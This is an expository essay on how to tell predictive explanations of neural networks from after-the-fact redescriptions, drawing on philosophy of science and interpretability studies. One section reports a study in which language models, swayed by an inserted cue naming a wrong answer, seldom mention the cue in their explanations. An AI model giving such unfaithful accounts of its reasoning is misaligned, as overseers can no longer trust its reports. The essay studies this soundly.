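# Telling predictive explanations of neural networks from after-the-fact redescriptions

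## What it means to explain a neural network's behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which are set by an automatic training procedure rather than by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks that take in text and output a probability for each possible next piece of it. Anyone who has a network's files can read every value and rerun any computation exactly, but that doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. Two research fields try to explain this. Researchers in the science of deep learning look for general laws of training, while those in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for the parts that produce a behaviour. Both fields have produced many explanations that fit what researchers had already seen, but fewer of these have correctly predicted what happens in a new setting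 or when someone alters the network.

Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a language model puts more probability on "are" than on "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. One possible explanation is that the model has learned subject-verb agreement. Another is that the numbers the network computes at "keys" include a signal for "plural", and that a later component carries this signal to the end of the phrase, where it raises the probability of "are". This second explanation is imaginary, but researchers propose accounts of this kind.

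Saying that a network prefers "are" after "keys" because "it has learned agreement" mostly renames the behaviour. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a candidate doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Such an account is a redescription, meaning that it restates observed behaviour and rules out no further observation. The plural-signal account, by contrast, makes a testable prediction. Replacing the signal at "keys" with the one the network computes for "key" should shift probability towards "is", and if it does not, the account is wrong. "It has learned agreement" can also become predictive if someone adds that the model will get agreement right across long relative clauses or with invented nouns. Whether an account is a redescription depends on how much its proponents commit themselves to, so the same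 sentence can be a redescription in one paper but not in another.

### The parts of a network and the tools for testing them

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every input. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. Training lowers it by gradient descent, which calculates the direction to move each weight, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. A network generalises when it also does well on data outside its training set.

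A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function to produce one number, its activation. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results back. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a weight for every earlier position and brings over a weighted mix of information from those positions. A circuit is a subset of such components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task.

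"Feature" is a more ambiguous word. It usually means a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space, where each activation is one coordinate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use the word both for the thing inside the network that carries a meaning and for the meaning itself. In the example, the pattern of activations at "keys" is the carrier and plurality is the meaning. What a network represents is a separate question from where and in what form it does so.

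Researchers mainly use four tools in these experiments. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as singular or plural, from the activations. In ablation, researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, then measure what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, as in the key-for-keys swap. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push behaviour one way.

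Probing a network's activations, removing information from them and patching them do not support equally strong claims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet before it counts as representing a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, patching in the plural signal should make the network treat a singular noun as plural. A probe alone can establish only the first condition, and activations may carry plenty of information that doesn't affect the output.

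### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* dates the recent philosophical discussion of explanation from the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential advocate was Carl Hempel. In the version that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a general law among its premises. The law has to be more than an accidental truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with the claim that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which, if true, is true only by coincidence.

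Deducing an outcome from a true generalisation is not enough to explain it. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Jones is a man who takes them, so Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is valid, but the pills do not explain the outcome. On James Woodward's interventionist theory, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, this is because taking away the pills would not change it. In this theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C alone would change E or its probability. To explain why E has the value it has, one gives a relation E = f(C), the actual value of C, and the values that E would take, according to the relation, if C were different. An explanation in this sense answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?"

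For Woodward, a relation can explain without being a universal law, as long as it holds under some interventions, and the wider the range of interventions, the more it explains. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the restoring force of a spring for moderate extensions X but fails when the extension is too large. Newton's law of gravity holds under a much wider range of changes. Woodward's criterion suits neural networks, where an account may hold for sentences built on one template and fail for those built on another. It also means that a claim about a network is incomplete until someone specifies the inputs and interventions for which it should hold.

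In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver argues that a model must describe the mechanism behind a phenomenon to explain it, and that merely fitting the phenomenon is not enough. Johann Balmer's formula accurately gives the wavelengths of a series of lines in the hydrogen spectrum as λ = 3645.6 × n²/(n² − 4), with n a whole number above 2, but it gives no reason why the lines fall where they do. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the nerve impulse reproduce a wide range of electrical behaviour, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. The equations became part of an explanation later, as other researchers worked out what the parts of the cell membrane do.

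Balmer's formula predicts the wavelengths of the lines in a series without giving a mechanism. Because it rules out lines at other wavelengths in the series, it is not a redescription in the sense used above. A law of training can also predict without giving a mechanism, and so can a geometric account, which explains behaviour by a shape, such as a circle in the activations or a flat valley in the loss. A mechanistic account describes the parts of a network, what each does and how they produce the behaviour together. Such an account may include a detailed diagram and still be false, or be so loose that no result could count against it. Prediction and mechanism are separate merits, so a paper can show one without showing the other.

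Craver argues that predictive success like that of Balmer's formula is not enough, because a model of the mechanism also shows when the regularity will fail and so gives more control. This requires a "how-actually" model, which describes the parts that produce the behaviour, rather than a "how-possibly" model, which describes parts that could produce it. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people multiply another way. So if an algorithm gives the same outputs as a network, that is weak evidence that the network uses it. Craver also warns that words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" often mark a gap in the account of a mechanism. This does no harm while everyone remembers the gap, but once they forget it, the word gives only an illusion of understanding. In an interpretability paper, "this head encodes plurality" may be shorthand for a set of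 measured effects, or it may, like "dormitive virtue", only rename what it is meant to explain.

More detail does not necessarily make a better explanation either. The full list of multiplications and additions that lead from input to output is a complete and correct account of any network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof of the result but enlightens nobody. Craver's critics in philosophy have argued more generally that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. They are surely right about networks, but it is hard to know which details to leave out.

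### Prediction against accommodation

When an account fits the evidence, it matters whether it could have failed to fit. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to.

Karl Popper made prediction the mark of science. He thought Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history could explain anything that might happen, because their defenders could always adjust the explanation afterwards, whereas Einstein's relativity made specific claims that observation could have refuted. Popper counted confirmations only when they came from risky predictions, which someone without the theory would have expected to fail. Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. Scientists will always patch a theory when results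 don't fit it, so Lakatos asked whether each patched version predicts some new and unexpected fact. He called a programme degenerating if its patches only accommodate results that are already known, even if it fits those results well.

Suppose that ablating exactly one of ten attention heads will destroy the model's preference for "are", and that on present knowledge each head is equally likely to be the one. A researcher has an account that implies it must be head 7, predicts this before running the experiment, and turns out to be right. This result had a probability of 1 if the account is correct, and 1/10 if the account is mistaken and head 7 is no more likely than any other head, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. Anyone who began by thinking the account five times less likely than its rival (odds of 1 to 5) should now think it twice as likely (10 to 5).

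Now suppose the researcher runs the experiment before choosing among ten equally plausible accounts, one for each head. If the odds that one of the ten is true are 1 to 5, the odds for each are 1 to 50. Head 7 breaks the behaviour, which rules out nine accounts and raises the odds of the seventh by a factor of ten, to 1 to 5. Those are the same odds the ten accounts had together before the experiment. One of them was bound to fit whatever the result, so the fit is no evidence that this style of explanation is on the right track. If the researcher publishes only the seventh account, a reader who doesn't know about the other nine will give it odds of 2 to 1.

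The arithmetic does not depend on whether the evidence was found before or after the hypothesis was proposed. John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", because a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other grounds behind it, and those grounds are what support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the standard example of a known fact that still counts as a prediction. Astronomers had measured the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but Einstein did not use it to build the theory, so the theory's success with it was a real test. Likewise, a prediction about a neural network is novel in the sense that matters if it follows from an account, was not used to build that account, and would not be expected on rival accounts.

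Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already seen, is risky because the theory may overfit, matching the accidents of the data set along with its pattern. They imagine two scientists, Penny, who builds a theory from part of the data and successfully predicts the rest, and Annie, who builds hers after seeing all of it. If outsiders can examine both theories and use a standard statistical score to weigh each one's fit against its number of adjustable parameters, knowing how the theories were built gives them no further reason to trust one over the other. If they cannot see how much adjusting went on, Penny's success is a sign that her theory did not overfit, and Annie has no comparable evidence for hers.

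Readers of interpretability papers usually can't tell how much an explanation was adjusted to fit the data. Researchers choose which prompts to use, which components to include, how to ablate them and what to measure, and a paper seldom lists the combinations that were tried and dropped. Few people in machine learning would accept a model based only on its score on the training set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an explanation's fit to existing data to that score, and its success with new data to a score on a held-out test set.

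Accommodation, or fitting a hypothesis to data already in hand, can provide excellent evidence for the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo's example is the average test score of a class. It is computed from the scores it describes, so it was bound to fit them, yet it could hardly be false. Colin Howson's example is estimating the proportion of black tickets in an urn of black and white ones from many draws with replacement. In both cases, a given set of data yields only one answer. John Worrall adds that data used to fill in a theory's details may not support the theory itself. If we assume that light is a wave, we can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the fringes in a two-slit experiment, but the fringes don't show that light is a wave. Once the wavelength is fixed, a different experiment with the same light can test the whole theory. In much good work on networks, researchers similarly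 use one set of inputs to fill in the details of an account, then test it with new inputs or an intervention. Dellsén also sees an advantage in accommodation, because a scientist who shaped the hypothesis to fit the data had less reason to doctor the data.

### Is there one explanation to find?

Researchers can disagree about what they are looking for when they try to explain a network's behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by a belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand, and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of such a description.

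Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, make the fullest attempt to define an explanation in mechanistic interpretability. They require it to have four properties. It must be about the network itself and not the surrounding software (model-level), refer to things that really exist in the network (ontic), trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output (causal-mechanistic), and make testable predictions (falsifiable). For example, an explanation of why a heated metal rod expands meets the causal condition if it says that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder and sit further apart, but not if it says only that all metals expand when heated. This definition is stricter than common usage. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, though a probe by itself finds only a correlation.

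The definition rests on the claim that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that the researcher's job is to uncover it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that the steps of an explanation match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. Their main argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, which holds that successful theories are probably close to the truth because it would be a miracle if badly wrong theories kept making successful new predictions. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts well has probably captured real structure in the world, and an explanation that correctly predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and remains correct when researchers intervene on them, has probably captured the network's real structure.

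The argument is only as good as the record of predictions behind it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests now in use may be much too weak to support the conclusion. Ptolemy's astronomy also made successful novel predictions, even though it wrongly put the earth at the centre. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also report that two research teams studied how small networks learn the same algebraic task and reached explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradict each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presses the point without rejecting realism. A claim that the network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and that evidence is missing when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

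Pragmatists treat two theories as equivalent for every practical purpose if they yield the same predictions and the same interventions, a view that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces to William James and John Dewey. Williams and colleagues take a similar view of how to divide a network into parts. They argue that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and control, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with a case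 in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods on one of Anthropic's Claude models.

*Causality is Key* warns that pragmatism, without discipline, becomes an excuse for claiming success on easy proxies while avoiding the question of whether the result generalises. For example, a researcher who steers a model by adding a direction to its activations may find that this makes the model more cautious. The researcher can then change the behaviour, but still doesn't know whether the model uses that direction without the intervention. If it doesn't, a monitor that tracks the direction won't detect anything.

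Realists and pragmatists differ less in practice than in their stated positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it, and that a rough one may be enough for steering a model while a safety guarantee would need a precise one. Pragmatists need explanations that hold up under interventions nobody has tried yet, and a true description of the mechanism is the most likely to do so. A realist would ask which of the two contradictory accounts of the algebraic task is true, and a pragmatist would ask whether the difference matters, but both would first have to find an intervention for which the accounts predict different results.

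## Tests that separate an explanation from a redescription

A redescription rules out no further observation, so the way to tell it from an explanation is to give the account a chance to fail. Researchers do this in six main ways:

- They state a result that would refute the account.
- They fix a prediction in advance and check it on new inputs, other models or new training runs.
- They intervene on the network after predicting which way the output will move and how far.
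- They ablate the parts that the account names, to see whether the behaviour needs them, and then ablate everything else, to see whether those parts are enough.
- They run the same analysis on a null model, which is a comparison system that lacks the claimed mechanism.
- They compare the account with the best rival account of the same behaviour.

An account can pass any one of these tests and still be wrong, and some of the tests can also reject correct accounts.

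### Stating a result that would refute the account

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised researchers for relying on intuition and striking pictures instead of falsifiable hypotheses. Intuition is a poor guide to systems with thousands of dimensions. For example, most of the probability in a one-dimensional bell curve lies near the centre, but in a high-dimensional version nearly all of it lies in a thin shell away from the centre. They also objected that researchers seldom said what result would count against a claim, and that many never ran controlled experiments to test whether an explanation helped anyone.

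One of their two case studies was finding the image that activates a neuron most strongly and naming the neuron after what the image shows. This can mislead. If a neuron responds to random noise, a method that computes its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate it. The claim that some image in a collection activates a neuron more than the others is hardly worth testing, since one of them nearly always will. "This neuron detects cats' ears, so ablating it will harm the recognition of cats more than of cars" is a better claim because it could easily be false.

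If no one can name a result that would refute an account, the account would fit anything. Being able to name one doesn't show that the account is true, or that anyone has looked for that result. Researchers can also rescue a refuted claim by narrowing it to the inputs where it held.

### Comparing the network with a null model

The other case study was saliency maps, which are heatmaps over an image that are supposed to show which parts mattered most to a network's classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly.

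Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several kinds of saliency map on networks with no useful knowledge. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains how a network classifies should change a great deal in both tests.

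Plain gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, although their ranking of pixels by signed importance was no longer related to the original ranking. People looking at these maps could not have told that the network had stopped working.

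Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges already look important to people, so a saliency map that highlights edges will seem like a good explanation whatever the network is doing. They cite one experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers and another in which the maps helped only a little.

A null model can also make a method look worse than it is. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Its maps highlighted the right object for the trained network and looked different for the random one.

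In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar experiment on a copy of BERT, a Google language model, with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Even in an untrained network, activations depend on the words in the sentence, so a probe can use the traces of words like "awful" to predict sentiment.

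The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error is chance variation between samples or training runs, including the false positives that come from running many tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The last failure is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when someone shows that a probe can read a concept and reports that the network computes it.

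The BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. A standard correction for multiple tests deals with the chance correlations. To deal with much of the mismatch, the paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on B null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

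With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In this test on sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the numbers that stand for each word at the input (the embeddings), and random layers preserve it. A probe's advantage over the random copies is therefore a better measure of what the layers have learned than its raw accuracy.

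A third experiment shows how the choice of null model changes what is being tested. The researchers trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Probes on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, meaning that they accounted for 45% of the variation in the coordinates. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised all the later layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had added some geographic information beyond what was in the embeddings. If the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have credited the later layers even with the information already in the embeddings.

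Random networks are a weak baseline, as the paper acknowledges. Beating that baseline shows that training affected the result, but not that it did so through the proposed mechanism.

### Interventions and ablations

The plural-signal account of "The keys to the cabinet" predicts that replacing the signal for "keys" with the signal for "key" will make "is" more likely, but that could easily happen by luck. If the signal carries the whole effect, this patch should raise the probability of "is" exactly as much as changing "keys" to "key" in the prompt does, which is much less likely to happen by luck. Interventions of this kind rule out the possibility that a pattern of activations merely accompanies the behaviour.

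Patching tests can mislead because almost any change to a network's activations has some effect. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that patching results depend on choices that the reported number may hide. An artificial prompt can push activations into states that don't occur with ordinary text, which produces spurious effects. Switching the measure from the model's probabilities to the raw scores behind them can change which components rank as most important.

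Ablating the parts named in an explanation tests whether they are necessary for the behaviour. If the behaviour survives, those parts may not have contributed to it. Researchers can also ablate everything else to test whether the named parts are sufficient, and if the behaviour fails, the explanation is incomplete. For circuits, they call the share of the behaviour that survives this second test "faithfulness".

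A necessity test can miss a part that matters, because other pathways may take over when it is removed, which researchers call the "hydra effect". It can also implicate a part that has no special role in agreement, since removing a component that the network needs for all fluent text will disrupt agreement too. Sufficiency is easy to achieve with a circuit that contains nearly the whole network. Lan and colleagues therefore describe a further condition, minimality, which requires that removing any single component of the circuit makes it match the network less well.

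### A worked example: does a model's explanation use the real cause?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) combined several of these tests. When a language model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or it might be a plausible story based on the answer alone. To find out which, the study introduced a known cause. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions included an added sentence saying that an expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (C). The named option was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The expert was mentioned in fewer than 2% of the explanations from two of these models and in 6.4% of those from the third.

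The models' silence about the cue settles nothing, because a model could use the cue in composing its explanation without mentioning it. Evidence from inside the network can also fall short, and Eftekharizadeh sums up the gaps in a chain:

present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used.

Information about the cue is present if a probe can read it from the activations. It is attributed if an analysis traces most of an effect to a few components. It is perturbable if changing the activations there changes the explanation. None of these shows that the information is causally used, which requires the explanation to depend on which option the cue pointed to.

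The proposed remedy is to pair every intervention with a matched null. This is a second intervention, built by the same procedure and applied in the same place, but without the information that is supposed to matter. Then

specificity = Δ(target intervention) − Δ(matched null),

where Δ is the size of the effect. Here Δ measures how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities for the first word of its explanation towards what they would be if the cue had named another wrong option. A Δ of 1 means that the intervention did as much as changing the cue itself.

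The most instructive result came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activations under one cue from those under another, which cancels out whatever depends only on the question, and used these differences to estimate a direction in activation space for each pair of options. The estimates had a high R² of 0.95 on questions left out of the fit. Erasing the activations' component along the relevant direction gave a Δ of 0.0028 (95% confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which is only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue but clearly above zero. Erasing random directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations, did not reproduce this effect.

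Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions in the same way after scrambling the labels for which option each cue had named. Erasing these directions gave a Δ between 0.0017 and 0.0022 in three repetitions, or 61 to 76% of the original effect. The specificity was therefore only about 0.001. Eftekharizadeh had decided beforehand that the scrambled directions must reproduce less than half of the effect, with the upper end of a 95% confidence interval also below half, so the claim failed. The typical edit was about the same size in both cases, so larger changes do not explain the effect of the scrambled directions.

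After a failure like this, the claim is not established, but it could still be true. The test covered one direction at a time, at one position in one layer, and the model could use the cue through another direction, a non-linear code or other components. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which tends to be an early one, and the model may use the information elsewhere. The null may also be too strict, because the scrambled fit reuses the real differences between cues, so its directions probably still contain some information about the options.

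Passing the test would not have settled the matter either. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed a version that replaced the activations' component along the direction instead of erasing it, as the other version did. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions. Changing the cue also changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and either change could account for the result.

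### Rival accounts and non-identifiability

A null model covers the possibility that no mechanism of the claimed kind exists, but a different mechanism is often the more serious threat. The two contradictory accounts of how small networks learn an algebraic task, mentioned earlier, had both passed peer review. Lan and colleagues report that a third study later found both partly right, though different experimental methods had made them hard to compare. Testing an account against its best rival excludes evidence that would support both equally well. This works only if the two predict different results, and it can't rule out rivals that nobody has thought of.

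To find out how many rival explanations there might be, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the candidates. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried both of the usual ways to look for an explanation.

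Researchers tried two ways of explaining how a neural network computes XOR. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. When they read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. The second way was to start from an algorithm and search for it in the network. They picked two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's internal steps under intervention, meaning that swapping in values from another input changed the network's output and the algorithm's output in the same way. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

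The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for large models. An explanation of an XOR network can be tested on only four combinations of inputs, so it has far fewer chances to fail than an explanation of a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away with size should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten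 zeros from ones.

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on either has corresponding effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network, even one with random weights, can be mapped onto any algorithm. Roughly, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but their conclusions then depend on the assumption that the network encodes information linearly.

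*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes allowing a narrower class of explanations, such as simpler probes or smaller circuits, when using probes and similar methods, because many models fit the same data. For ablation and circuit-finding, it proposes more varied interventions, because a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient.

The paper gives a minimal example of the second problem. A network receives an input X that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. Setting just one node to 0 leaves the output correct, because the other node still copies X. Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) therefore have perfect faithfulness. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one, which includes both nodes, and leaves a tie between the other two. If A is set to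 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the account that includes only B predicts 0. The account that includes only A fails in the same way when B is set to 1, so only the account that includes both nodes predicts both results.

The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but they usually aren't in a large network. The drawback of narrowing the class of explanations is that the restriction is an unproven assumption. When several explanations survive, *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them, or at least saying that the evidence is insufficient to choose between them.

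Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions. A pragmatist can likewise accept two different circuits as explanations of the same network, which is reasonable when they agree about every intervention that matters. The accounts in the two-node example agree on ordinary inputs but disagree when someone sets A to 1. A researcher who picks one of them because it has fit so far therefore has no reason to trust it in a new situation.

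### Predictions and thresholds fixed in advance

The study of explanations and cues also shows why predictions should be fixed before looking at new data. In a preliminary sample of 58 questions, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had a small effect of the predicted sign, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The effect disappeared on the larger set of questions held back for the final test. If Eftekharizadeh had been free to stop at the first favourable sample, the chance result could have been mistaken for a real effect. Fixing a prediction guards against this and against changing the explanation to fit the data without saying so, but it offers little protection if no result could have contradicted the prediction.

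McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, shows both sides of this. McCann trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to check whether sequences of brackets match, wrote a complete specification of what it computes, and set four numerical thresholds before the analysis:

| What the test compares | Threshold | Error it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of the specification and the network | average divergence below 0.0001 | The specification gives different answers |
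| Their weights, after allowing for equivalent arrangements | largest mean squared error below 0.001 | The specification uses different weights |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching single components | correlation above 0.99 | The causal pathways are wrong |
| Predicted and measured damage from ablating single components | correlation above 0.99 | The importance of components is wrong |

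Only the first test could fail on the original network, and the specification missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann had built the specification from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The patching and ablation tests were more demanding at first. McCann planned to predict the effects with a common gradient-based shortcut, but over five training runs the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effect, apart from rounding. After that change the two tests could not fail, so setting their thresholds in advance achieved little. McCann says that passing them is no evidence that the specification is right.

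The account of the first network failed to meet the thresholds when McCann applied it to others trained from different random starting points. The correlations between predicted and measured effects fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, far below 0.99. McCann attributes the drop to the networks computing the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to one another. This explanation was more than a way to save the account because it made a prediction of its own, which McCann tested on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. A single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, was enough to make a set of features found in one copy work almost as well in another.

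Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that every interpretability claim be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and under small changes to the inputs. It is predictive if it implies what should happen under conditions nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the usual sense in machine learning, where any model output counts as a "prediction".

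A translation model that renders "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article *el* illustrates the need for prediction. Suppose a neuron drives this choice, and suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit every example like those in the training data, no matter how many are tested. The readings predict different responses to a woman who is a doctor and to a man who is not, so only cases like these can show which is right.

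Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on falsifiability, prediction and reproducibility, and find that none meets all three standards. Probing does well only on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which make a network pass its decision through concepts chosen by experts, do well only on falsifiability. Sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features, score "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility. Pictures of where a model's attention goes fail on all three. These ratings are rough because so much depends on what a researcher claims. An attention picture predicts nothing by itself, but a researcher can use one to choose a head to ablate and predict how much accuracy the model will lose, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

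## The information bottleneck: does compression explain generalisation?

A large network can memorise a training set with shuffled labels, so it is puzzling that networks trained on correct labels usually do well on new data. The information bottleneck theory is one of several proposed explanations. It holds that training makes a network's layers discard most of their information about the input and keep what matters for predicting the label. The theory was specific enough to test, and other researchers began testing it within a year.

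### Mutual information and the bottleneck

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy in bits is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with eight equally likely values has 3. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activations T is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

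I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

Here H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input that remains after observing the activations. I(X;T) ranges from zero, when the activations carry no information about the input, to H(X), when they identify the input exactly and no uncertainty remains.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to summarise data for a purpose. If Y is the thing to predict, the best summary T minimises

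I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalises every bit that T keeps about the input, and the second rewards every bit it keeps about Y. The number β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. As β goes from very small to large, the best summary goes from keeping nothing to keeping everything relevant to Y. For photographs of cats and dogs in equal numbers, an ideal summary needs only 1 bit, to record which animal is shown, and can drop the pose and the background.

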